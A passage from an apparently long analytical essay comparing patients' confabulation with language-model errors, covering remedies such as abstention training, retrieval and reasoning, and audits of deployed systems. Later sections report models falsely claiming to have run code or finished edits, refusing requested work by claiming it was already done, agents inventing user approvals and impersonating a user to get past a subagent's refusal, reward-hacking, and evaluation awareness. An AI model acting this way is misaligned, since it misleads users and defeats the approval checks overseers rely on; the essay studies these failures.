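The errors about Obama's birthplace, the African researcher and the language of the film involve misplaced content, because none of them depends on when something was true. Answers that name a former office-holder as the current one are the best candidates for misplacement in time. But a patient such as C, who thought it was 1976, also had a mistaken sense of the present, and it is less clear that a model has any sense of the present.

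van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured it in two ways. They had models complete phrases such as "In 1960 there" and noted the year at which present and future verbs became more likely than past ones. In 13 base models, this implicit present was on average about ten months away from the end of the training data. They also asked models directly for the current year. After post-training, the two answers were usually close.

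When the researchers told a model that it was some other year, the model stated the new year in 94.6 per cent of trials, but its choice of verbs matched that year in only 1.7 per cent. Further training on text with shifted dates moved the year implied by the verbs to the target in only one of eight models. A chatbot can therefore say that it is 2026 and still choose verbs as though it were 2023. Patients are not always consistent about the present either. C gave his age as 42, although he would have been about 35 in 1976.

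A date in the question seems to be another clue that helps select a fact. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied sentences such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the answer changes from Real Madrid to Juventus if the year is 2020. In four open models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the year influenced the answer by two routes. It changed the hidden state at Ronaldo's name in the early and middle layers, and information about the year also passed directly to the last token from the middle layers onwards.

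When Niwa and colleagues copied the hidden state at the person's name from a 2020 sentence into a 2010 one, the 2020 answer became more likely and the 2010 answer less likely, while answers for other years hardly changed. A general adjustment for the year, estimated from other people, reproduced at most about a quarter of this effect, so the models had combined the year with the particular person. The two routes contributed roughly independently, and the models used both for most questions. However, the researchers analysed only correct answers, so they did not show which route fails when a model gives an outdated answer.

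A language model can answer with a familiar old fact when the question has no date, or even when a year is one of several clues. This is closer to Dalla Barba's theory, in which patients mistake something well learned for a present event, than to Schnider's reality filter. Hossain and colleagues suggest that models give older facts because those facts have appeared more often in training text, but they tested this only indirectly. None of these experiments tested for a counterpart to Schnider's filter.

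Correction also works differently. Telling the woman in Bern that her children were adults did not correct her error, whereas adding a line with the date usually gets a model to give the newer name if both names are in its weights. The model's correction does not last because the weights stay the same, so the next undated question can bring back the old name.

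## Trials of remedies: does each kind of error need its own fix?

If gap-filling, misplacement and failed monitoring are separate faults, a remedy for one should help less with the others. Adding a date to the question fits this pattern, since it helps only when the model has learned the newer fact. Clinicians and developers have tried broader remedies, and a few of their results show which errors disappeared.

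### A treatment for patients

*Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* (Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial of 20 patients at a hospital in Granada. All had been confabulating for at least three months after a brain injury, with no sign of improvement. They told false memories when questioned and acted on them, for example by trying to leave for work. Ten began treatment at once, while the other ten first spent three weeks on a waiting list.

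The treatment took nine sessions over three weeks. In each session, the patient studied 12 items, such as words, news stories or family photographs, and tried to recall them immediately and again ten minutes later. The therapist then went through the answers and showed the original items again, so that the patient had no reason to doubt the corrections. The therapist told the patient to think before answering and explained that giving no answer was better than guessing.

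To measure the effect, the researchers held three sessions without feedback before and after the treatment, using other items. A patient could give up to 72 correct answers. The table shows the averages:

| | Treated: before | Treated: after | Waiting: before | Waiting: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulations | 30.0 | 8.1 | 29.9 | 35.5 |
| Correct answers | 22.0 | 42.6 | 20.9 | 22.0 |
| No answer | 26.3 | 22.3 | 29.5 | 19.2 |

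Five of the waiting patients stayed long enough to receive the treatment, and their average then fell to 11.0 confabulations. Of all 15 patients who completed the treatment, two still occasionally acted on false memories afterwards.

Unanswered items did not become more common and correct answers nearly doubled, so the patients had not simply learned to keep quiet when unsure. Triviño and colleagues infer that the patients' ability to check their memories had survived the injury but had gone unused. The patients still did poorly on ordinary recall tests, and three weeks seemed too short to rebuild a damaged ability. On this account, the fault occurs before checking would begin. Normally, several memories compete, and the resulting uncertainty prompts a check. In these patients, one memory comes to mind without competition, so they feel no doubt and never check it.

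The argument from speed is reasonable but indirect. The therapists trained attention, recall and checking together, and closer attention while studying the items could alone have produced more correct answers. The researchers also counted guesses, confusions of time or place, mixtures of several items and bizarre answers as confabulations but reported only the total, so the trial cannot show whether feedback works better on gap-filling than on misplacement.

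The trial was also small, the therapist knew which patients were receiving treatment, and the claim that the benefit lasts 18 months is based on one patient. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Neuropsychological Rehabilitation of Spontaneous Confabulation* lists a completed replication with 57 participants but gives no results. The replication's comparison groups are healthy people and brain-injured patients who do not confabulate, so it cannot rule out natural recovery, which the earlier trial did by using a waiting list.

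A Dutch trial took nearly the opposite approach. Errorless learning teaches patients everyday tasks while keeping them from making mistakes, and staff avoid confronting them about false statements. *The effect of errorless learning on psychotic and affective symptoms* (2018) compared 51 patients with Korsakoff's syndrome who received this training with 31 who received usual care. Provoked confabulations declined in the trained group. Brooks (2022), in *Exploring the clinical management of confabulation within neuropsychology services*, adds that spontaneous confabulations did not change in either group.

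This is a single dissociation, and the Granada treatment reduced both kinds of confabulation, so the spontaneous kind may just need a more direct treatment. The patients also differed, because the Granada trial excluded people with a history of alcohol abuse.

One earlier case suggests better monitoring can be enough. Therapists taught a man to press a clicker whenever he noticed himself swearing, and expected his confabulations to decline as well. His swearing fell by more than three quarters, and his delusional outbursts fell from an average of 5.65 a day to 0.15. Natural recovery is unlikely to explain this, since his injury was six years old, but the result comes from a single patient.

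Brooks reviewed 13 treatment studies, ten of them case studies, and found none in which clinicians chose a treatment to suit the type of confabulation. Francis, MacCallum and Pierce (2021) identified ten types of intervention in *Interventions for confabulation* and found that most of them reduced or eliminated confabulations, but they rated most of the studies as poor. It is still unclear whether the clinical forms need different treatments, mainly because hardly anyone has studied the question.

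### Training models to abstain

When a model makes up an answer to fill a gap in its knowledge, the simplest remedy is to teach it to say "I don't know". Developers can train it with the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues, which deducts points for a wrong answer but not for abstaining. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes TruthRL, which sets the penalty at 1 point, and Reinforced Hesitation, which trains a separate model for each penalty value.

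During such training, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and an algorithm makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained Llama 3.1 8B in this way on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions and compared several rewards. KARL is their own method. The table gives the results on new questions from the same collection:

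| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, but the prompt invites the model to abstain | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Plain reward: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for anything else | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Fixed penalty of 1 for a wrong answer (TruthRL) | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

The plain reward shows how many questions Llama can learn to answer when wrong guesses aren't penalized. Compared with the plain reward, the fixed penalty removed 32 percentage points of wrong answers and 21 points of correct ones, so the model lost about two correct answers for every three errors it avoided. KARL lost one correct answer for every two errors avoided. Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses, which a developer might not want to keep.

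The fixed penalty did more damage to Qwen 2.5 7B, which abstained on 83 per cent of the questions and answered only 12 per cent correctly, down from 23 per cent before training. Gao and colleagues call the cause an "abstention trap". If a group contains wrong answers and abstentions but nothing correct, the abstentions score above average and become more likely. Such groups are common early in training, so the model learns to abstain before it learns which questions it can answer. In one setting Llama ended up declining every question, so all its responses earned the same reward and it stopped learning.

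KARL avoids this problem by changing the reward from question to question. It penalizes abstaining as much as a mistake if at least one answer in the group is correct, and gives abstaining the full reward if none is. In a first phase, it uses the plain reward for half the questions, which encourages the model to try to answer.

This rule divides questions by whether the model ever gives a right answer, much as Kim and colleagues separated semantic illusions from persistent errors. KARL therefore comes close to giving each kind of error its own remedy. But when Gao and colleagues used the divided reward without the first phase, Llama answered 36 per cent correctly and abstained on 50 per cent, hardly better than with the fixed penalty. Sorting the questions added little to KARL's advantage, most of which came from letting the model practise answering first.

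The training carried over to a new subject. On biomedical questions, KARL cut Llama's wrong answers from 43.9 to 9.5 per cent, while correct answers rose from 55.8 to 57.7 per cent. It is less clear whether the training carries over to a different kind of error, because Gao and colleagues did not separate guesses from misplaced associations. Cheang and colleagues did separate them, and found that a model trained to decline guesses seldom declined misplaced associations.

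Other researchers have also adjusted the reward to limit unnecessary refusals. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a paper on models that search for information, reduces the reward for declining a question as the model becomes more likely to answer it correctly.

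### Facts a model has stored but cannot recall

Abstaining is a poor remedy if the model has learned the fact and could produce it with more effort. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the text that leads up to that fact and asking it to supply the missing part.

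They then asked four questions about each fact without the surrounding text, two in each direction. For example, a model might be asked where the band Oasis played its first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A fact counted as known only if the model usually got all four right.

The strongest models had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but could not directly recall between a quarter and a third of them. When the models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had stored but could not recall, and 5 to 20 per cent of the facts they had not stored. These figures come from models trained to reason. Their answers also became more consistent, so the improvement did not come only from more varied guesses.

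This is the most direct test of one remedy on two kinds of error in leading models. Its results also differ from those for smaller models, in which Simhi and colleagues attributed most errors to missing knowledge. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85 per cent in the smallest model (1 billion weights) to 23 per cent in the largest (27 billion). Gap-filling therefore probably explains a smaller share of errors about fairly prominent facts in large models, though this may not hold for obscure facts that never reached Wikipedia.

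A failure to recall is not necessarily a misplacement, because a model that has stored the right fact might still produce a random guess or a fact about another band. Calderon and colleagues recorded whether answers were wrong but did not classify the wrong answers.

### Errors with the right passage supplied

Retrieval instead uses a search system to find relevant documents and put passages from them into the prompt, so the model need not rely on its weights. This should work for missing facts, and in the comparison by Kim and colleagues, only outside knowledge corrected a meaningful share of persistent errors. Any error that remains when the prompt contains the answer must have a cause other than a missing fact.

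Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, separated these cases by asking whether the passages held enough information to answer the question. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to classify the cases, and it was correct on 93 per cent of 115 difficult, human-labelled examples. When the information was sufficient, large models of the time, such as GPT-4o, did very well but still made some errors, while smaller ones, such as Gemma 2, often gave false answers or abstained.

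A passage counts as "sufficient" here if it supports a plausible answer, even a false one, so some of the remaining errors may be accurate copies of mistakes in the source.

When the passages were insufficient, the large models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. But models also answered 35 to 62 per cent of such questions correctly, using what they had learned or partial clues in the text. A rule that made them abstain whenever the passages were insufficient would prevent many correct answers, much as abstention training does.

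Later studies report very different error rates. *VisRAG2.0* (2025) tested a model that answers questions about retrieved images. Before the researchers trained it to use evidence, the model answered 24 per cent of queries correctly and 35 per cent incorrectly even with correct retrieval. *SoK* (2026) cites error rates of up to 33 per cent in legal research tools that use retrieval.

By contrast, *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) found that two commercial systems gave wrong answers to only about 2 per cent of 3,000 questions, leaving aside questions that tested gaps in their documents. Nearly all these wrong answers came with retrieved evidence attached, but this is less informative because one of the systems attached evidence to almost everything. In a third of one system's failures in a pilot, the retrieved text contained the right answer, but the system abstained or answered wrongly.

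Retrieval can therefore fill a gap without preventing misplacement. It may even make misplacement more likely, because each retrieved passage adds names and dates that the model could put in the wrong answer, as it did with "Japanese" when a sentence about Honda came before a question about a film.

### Checking the answer a second time

If the fault lies in monitoring, it should help to have the model or a separate program check answers before the user sees them. When Gemma 3 27B checked its own answers, it rejected about a third of the wrong ones and endorsed the rest. Results from Calderon and colleagues suggest that such checks might succeed when the model is shown the right answer. GPT-5 recalled 83 per cent of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the original text, but only 74 per cent when the question reversed it. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were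 generally no harder for the 13 models tested, so a model can recognise a right answer that it failed to produce.

An ordinary second pass puts the model's own first answer in front of it, which may be wrong. The check can then reject the answer but has to find a replacement by another route. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared methods of repairing 916 answers from retrieval systems. Some only deleted unsupported claims, while others could also rewrite them. Three other language models then judged the results:

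| Judge | Answers still judged false after rewriting | Reduction from the original answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65.2% | 28.4 points |
| Llama | Not given | 20.9 points |
| Gemma | 97.7% | 1.5 points |

All three judges rated fewer answers false after deletion than after rewriting. This resembles the failed repairs in mathematics, where a probe could detect a faulty solution but not fix it. However, deletion can remove a true detail along with a false one in the same sentence. The judges' ratings also differed so much that the choice of judge mattered more than the repair. With Gemma as the judge, rewriting appeared to have almost no effect.

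A separate check can do better when it has information that the model did not use. Joren and colleagues had a second, small model decide whether to release each answer, based on the main model's confidence and on whether the retrieved passages were sufficient to answer the question. The share of released answers that were correct rose by 2 to 10 per cent for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models.

Self-checking is most likely to confirm an error when the association that produced the answer also makes it look right on a second reading. *SoK* describes a further danger in systems that search and reason in several rounds, where the model's false claim from one round can enter the next as context and the model may then treat it as evidence.

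### Fewer broken rules, more false details

Reasoning lets a model check its answer against the request, but meeting the request can conflict with telling the truth. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten famous journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics, with reasoning turned on or kept to a minimum. In computer science, much of the best-known work appears at conferences rather than in journals. The prompt required the models to fill in every detail and allowed no explanation, so they could not decline. Twenty students looked up the 250 references from each condition.

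| | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini, minimal reasoning | Gemini, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper, but not from a journal | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Real paper, altered to look like a journal article | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| Paper that does not exist | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| None of these errors | 12.4% | 65.2% | 21.2% | 49.2% |

The models broke the rule much less often with reasoning, but they altered or invented more references. One model attributed "Autoformer", a well-known conference paper, to an IEEE journal and supplied a volume and page numbers to match. Niimi concludes that reasoning replaces honest violations with distortions that are harder to detect. A reader who searches for the title will find a real paper and may not notice that the journal is wrong.

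The trade-off was less one-sided than this conclusion suggests. The count in the last row, which follows from the other three, grew more than fivefold for GPT-5.2, although it includes references with small mistakes. That model made 154 fewer violations and 22 more distortions and inventions. Its fully accurate references rose from 140 to 166, regardless of where the papers had appeared. Gemini's fell from 158 to 123, so reasoning made Gemini worse for a user who cares more about accuracy than about journals. The rise in invented papers was statistically significant only for Gemini.

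The altered references seem to combine two mechanisms. The paper is real but the journal is wrong, which looks like misplacement, while the volume and page numbers fill a gap that the wrong journal created. HW did something similar when he said that his children were adopted. Niimi recommends giving models an alternative to answering, such as permission to say "I don't know". The therapists in Granada gave their patients the same permission.

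### Remedies by kind of error

Two of these remedies seem to work on opposite kinds of error. Reasoning mostly recovers facts that a model has stored, while training a model to decline guesses mostly affects other guesses. This would be close to a double dissociation if both results came from the same model, with errors sorted in the same way. But Calderon and colleagues sorted facts by whether a model could complete the original text, and counted correct answers as successes. Cheang and colleagues sorted errors by how much the answer depended on the person's name, and counted refusals as successes.

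In the table, "tested" means that researchers measured the remedy's effect on that kind of error or a close stand-in. "Inferred" means that the entry is based on how the remedy works or on indirect evidence.

| Remedy | Missing knowledge | Knowledge misplaced or not recalled | Failed monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to abstain | Tested by Cheang and colleagues: 82% of guesses declined | Tested by Cheang and colleagues: at most 33% of misplaced associations declined | Inferred: helps if the model has a usable sign of doubt |
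| Reasoning before answering | Tested by Calderon and colleagues: 5–20% of facts recovered | Tested by Calderon and colleagues: 40–65% of facts recovered | Inferred: allows a check, but may favour the request over the truth |
| Outside knowledge, including retrieval | Tested by Kim and colleagues: about 20% of persistent errors corrected | Tested by Kim and colleagues: semantic illusions corrected more often | Inferred: little help, since models often answer from insufficient passages |
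| Second pass by the same model | Inferred: can withdraw an answer but not supply the fact | Inferred: can correct an answer if the right one comes up | Tested by Kumaran and colleagues: 32% of wrong answers rejected, 68% endorsed |
| Feedback on every error, in patients | Inferred: should reduce guessing | Inferred: should reduce confusions of time and place | Inferred by Triviño and colleagues from the speed of recovery |

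## Observations of systems in use

Commercial chatbots may state wrong facts, invent references, or report work they never did. Laboratories and independent testers regularly count wrong facts. Evidence about invented references and false reports of work comes mostly from audits, small user studies, and incidents that developers have chosen to publish.

### Wrong answers and abstentions

The most useful current figures come from a test of specialised knowledge that models take without searching the web. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, designed it to penalise wrong guesses but not abstentions. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes the results and removed the questions that had become too easy in October 2026. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives accuracy and two other measures:

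net score = percentage correct − percentage wrong

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + abstentions)

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it leaves out correct answers. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, so a model that answers almost every question correctly can still have a high rate. The table compares two leading models from autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis lists the accuracy and net score for Claude Fable 5.1, and the net score and hallucination rate for Gemini 4 Carbon. The other entries are approximate values calculated from the formulas.

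| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Abstained or partly right | 10% | 37% |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |

Fable answered more questions correctly than Gemini, but it gave more than four times as many wrong answers. Excluding partly right answers, about 76 per cent of Fable's answers were correct, compared with 93 per cent of Gemini's. Gemini would therefore suit users who cannot check the answers, while Fable would suit those who can. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4 per cent, but its net score was not among the top three, which means it answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

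Newer models appeared in November. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second for accuracy on this test. A model can score high on accuracy and still give many wrong answers, as Fable 5.1 did.

Laboratories also run the test themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 also covers Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards, and gives Mythos a net score equivalent to 57. The 11-point difference from Fable's score probably has little to do with knowledge. Anthropic published its figure before Artificial Analysis removed the easy questions, and Fable's safeguards can route a question to a less capable model.

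Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more correct and more wrong answers. Its net score was almost the same, so it added about as many wrong answers as correct ones. If the two models know about the same amount, Mythos 5.1 was right only about half the time on the extra questions it attempted.

### The same total from different faults

Suppose two models each answer 22 per cent of questions wrongly. One guesses whenever it has not learned a fact, while the other has learned the facts but gives a better-known person's details instead. Grading each answer as correct, wrong or abstained would give both models the same score, though they might need different remedies.

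Other research gives only a rough idea of the mix of causes. Calderon and colleagues found that leading models had stored nearly all of a set of facts from Wikipedia but often failed to recall them. Many wrong answers about prominent facts may therefore come from failed recall rather than missing knowledge. Missing knowledge may be more common in the 41 specialised topics that AA-Omniscience covers.

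Some false statements result from following instructions rather than from a gap or a misplaced association. In a test of honesty under pressure, Mythos 5.1 sometimes followed instructions to assert falsehoods, for example that the moon landing was faked. In its written reasoning, it identified the claim as false but treated the request as low in harm.

In July 2026, Anthropic also reported a "surprising number of cases" in which another model, Claude Opus 5, confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. This is closer to the monitoring failure in which a sign of doubt exists but does not affect the answer. A user who saw only the answer could not distinguish this failure from a confident misconception.

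### Invented references

A false reference can reveal more about how it was produced than a wrong date can, because an auditor can check its author, title and journal separately. Walters and Wilder did this in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023). They had two versions of ChatGPT write short literature reviews and checked all 636 references. They found that 55 per cent of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18 per cent of those from GPT-4 cited works that did not exist. Among the references to real works, 43 per cent of those from GPT-3.5 and 24 per cent of those from GPT-4 contained substantive errors.

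Real works cited with substantive errors made up about 19 per cent of all references from GPT-3.5 and 20 per cent from GPT-4. GPT-4 invented far fewer works but distorted real ones about as often. This could reflect two separate faults, or a single fault that became milder, so that some references went from invented to distorted while others went from distorted to correct. Both models are now old, but Niimi found both kinds of error in newer ones.

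Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, examined false references in published papers, whereas researchers had requested the references discussed above for a test. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, had found 100 false references in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Ansari classified 66 as total fabrications and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. Most of the others used a real identifier that belonged to a different paper, or contained unfilled placeholders.

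Total fabrications may make up a smaller share of all false references than of those the audit found, because a search for a nonexistent title finds nothing, while one wrong author on a real title can easily be missed. The audit also missed any false references that writers corrected before publication.

A fabricated source can contain real details. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, lawyers filed a brief that cited "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", a decision ChatGPT had invented. The judge, Kevin Castel, found that the supposed decision named real judges and carried the docket number of an unrelated case. One of the named judges normally sat on a different court. When one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was a real case, ChatGPT answered that it was.

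An auditor could label this decision "wholly invented" because no such case exists, or "recombined" because the judges and the number do, but neither label identifies the mechanism. If ChatGPT had learned of no suitable case, it was filling a gap, partly with misplaced details, much as Marín's human writer answered a question about CRISPR with facts about protein folding. Asking again could help to distinguish a guess from a false association, since guesses tend to vary more. Auditors of papers and court filings can rarely do this, because they do not know the prompt and often do not know the model.

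### Reports of work that never happened

In April 2025 the research laboratory Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, a study of a reasoning model that OpenAI was about to release. The model had no tool for running code in these tests, but it often claimed to have run some. When asked for a large random prime number, it gave a number that was not prime and described checks it claimed to have carried out. When challenged, it attributed the error to a copying mistake and said the original number was lost because it had closed the program. In another conversation it claimed to have done a calculation on a laptop outside ChatGPT.

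These excuses resemble secondary confabulations such as HW's adoption story. Transluce suggested a cause that applies particularly to reasoning models, which is that the software discards their written reasoning after each reply. When a user asks how the model reached an earlier answer, it can no longer read that reasoning, so any detailed explanation fills a real gap. This could account for the excuses, but not for the original claim to have run code.

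In a similar case from 2026, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and proposed two strategies. It could not run code, but it reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". Anthropic examined the model's hidden states with a natural language autoencoder, which describes them in words. The descriptions at the tokens that made the claim included "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment".

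If the descriptions are accurate, the model represented the test as fictitious while reporting the result. A confabulating patient believes the story, so this case looks less like confabulation than most factual errors do. However, a model generated the descriptions, and they may contain mistakes. They may also reflect how the passage would look to any reader who knew that the session could not run code.

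False reports seem to have become rarer in Anthropic's models, though the measured rate depends heavily on the method. During training, an automated classifier looked for clear cases in which a model's final report contradicted what it had done. On a shared set of tasks, it flagged 0.59 per cent of attempts by Claude Opus 4.6, 0.46 per cent by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.18 per cent by Mythos 5.1. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a separate Anthropic test found 65.2 per cent of Sonnet 4.6's coding summaries dishonest, compared with 4.6 per cent of Fable 5's. Sonnet's rate was more than a hundred times as high on that test as in training, so the order of the models is more informative than either percentage.

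The improvement may not extend to every developer. In *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, Owen (2026) relays a report by The New Stack that GPT-6.2 Astra was twice as likely to conceal failures in its coding work when OpenAI tested it. Owen notes that the headline does not name the comparison model.

### Claims made before the action

Chen and Kristensson at Cambridge studied false reports from ordinary users' sessions. For *A Taxonomy of Confabulations and the Perception-Reality Gap* (2026), they built a virtual-reality editor around GPT-5.2 and asked 24 people to furnish an office, restyle a loft and add buildings to a city. They reviewed all 1,612 exchanges and found errors in 437. They broaden the word "confabulation" further by applying it to every error, including armchairs that overlap with tables.

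Most of the errors concerned where objects were placed. But in 28 exchanges, the system wrongly reported that it had already done what the user wanted and refused to act. In nine others, it reported that an edit, deletion or undo had succeeded when it had failed or only partly worked. For example, the system reported to one participant that a chair was gone when it was still in the room.

The editor's design suggests a simple explanation for claims like the one about the chair. GPT-5.2 wrote its message to the user and its instructions for the scene in the same reply, before other software tried to carry out the instructions. The message "deleted" was therefore a prediction worded as a report, because the model had no result yet to remember or check. A developer could prevent this error without altering the model by having the software confirm the change before it displays any message.

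Other errors in the study look more like gap-filling. The editor's list of materials used the ending "_st" for semitransparent versions, but nobody had told the model this. In 20 exchanges, it treated the ending as the name of a style and applied the material without mentioning doubt. The researchers know exactly which fact the model lacked, which they seldom do when the gap is in its training text.

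### Agents that act on a false record

A false report matters more when an agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps, acts on it. Anthropic describes several incidents from its own use of Fable 5.1. In one, the software required the user's explicit approval for a deletion, and Fable invented a quotation from the user that began "Bypass limit for deletes please". In another, Fable was counting consecutive alerts that no human had answered. It claimed that a user, whose name it had made up, had told it "well done Claude!", and it reset the count to zero.

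Patients with the behaviourally spontaneous form also act on events that did not happen, as the woman in Bern did when she packed to go and feed her little boy. The agent that reset its count is the closer parallel, because the praise it invented had no obvious use. The invented approval removed an obstacle to the task, an advantage of a kind the patients did not get from their beliefs.

The patients' false beliefs also had a source. The woman had once had a small child to feed, whereas Anthropic identifies no earlier message from which Fable could have taken the approval. The patients were also disoriented, but nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that Fable had lost track of its task. A developer can also correct an agent's record directly, which nobody could do with the woman's memory of the little boy. Until it is deleted, a false quotation stays in the text that the agent reads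 at each step, where it can influence later actions.

The virtual-reality editor is a better example of an old record guiding a present action. In the city scene, the false claims that a task was "already done" typically came after the system had put buildings outside the permitted area. It treated that placement as correct and refused to move the buildings. This is a little like the retired psychiatrist who kept going to look for her patients, except that she could see the empty room, while GPT-5.2 had only written data about the scene and its past edits.

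An agent may take its own false record for the truth in some cases but not in others. Anthropic's descriptions of hidden states suggested that in one group of incidents, the model represented the user as having approved an action that the user had not approved. They suggested that in another group, it represented its own statement as made up. Only the first group resembles sincere error. Anthropic does not report how many incidents belonged to each group or link the invented quotation about deletion to either.

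Another incident was plainly not a mistake about the past. A subagent, a helper program started by Fable, refused to post a code review because it had no direct order from the user. Fable wrote in its reasoning that a message from another program was not consent. Fable then started a new subagent with a message in which it impersonated the user and claimed that the user had written the review. A safety check blocked the command.

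### A faulty mechanism or a rewarded habit?

No single mechanism explains all these cases. The editor's misreading of "_st" is gap-filling. When it refused to move misplaced buildings, it relied on a real record but failed to check it. The invented test of the browser game also filled a gap, but there was apparently a sign that the result was fictitious, so a monitoring failure in the narrow sense would have to mean that the sign had no influence.

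Training rewards may explain that lack of influence. If a grader sees only the final report, a convincing claim to have tested the code can receive the same reward as a real test, just as a lucky guess scores the same as knowledge under right-or-wrong grading. Transluce raised this possibility for o3, suggesting that a model rewarded for correct final answers and trained with a code tool may continue to describe using the tool when it no longer has it.

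Anthropic's account of its training shows that rewards can misfire in this way. About half of the environments in which it trained Mythos 5.1 to operate a computer either encouraged cheating or left an easy opportunity for it. The model then cheated in around 15 per cent of new computer tasks built to test for this. However, the cheating consisted of hunting for answer files or tampering with the software, not false reporting. False reports declined between Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5.1, which suggests that training can affect them too, but the models differ in many other ways.

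Rewards and mechanisms can be parts of the same explanation, since a reward could teach a model to ignore its own doubt. But rewards cannot explain a report that the software displays before the action happens. Researchers could test this division by training two copies of a model and penalizing only one for unsupported claims about its own actions. If rewards cause invented test runs, these should become rarer in the penalized copy, while misunderstandings of an ambiguous label should stay about as common.

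### How far the observations reach

Anthropic found agents working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the replies it monitored internally. The figure includes only the cases its monitoring caught, and an agent may produce many replies in a single task, so the share of affected tasks could be higher. The descriptions of hidden states come mostly from conversations that Anthropic had already flagged as concerning, so they can show that a kind of error exists but not how common it is. Researchers outside the company cannot repeat the analysis on its models.

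Laboratory tests have a different weakness, which is that models may recognise them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic's internal readings linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of audit conversations with Mythos 5.2, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic does little to estimate how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, so the model's rate of false reports in ordinary use could be higher or lower than in tests.

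OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy say that the card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its tests.

User reports would not fill the gap, because users miss many errors. In the office and city scenes, where errors were most common, Chen and Kristensson's participants systematically underestimated the number of errors. They readily noticed objects that collided or landed outside the permitted area, but often overlooked cases in which the system had misinterpreted a request and continued without alerting them.
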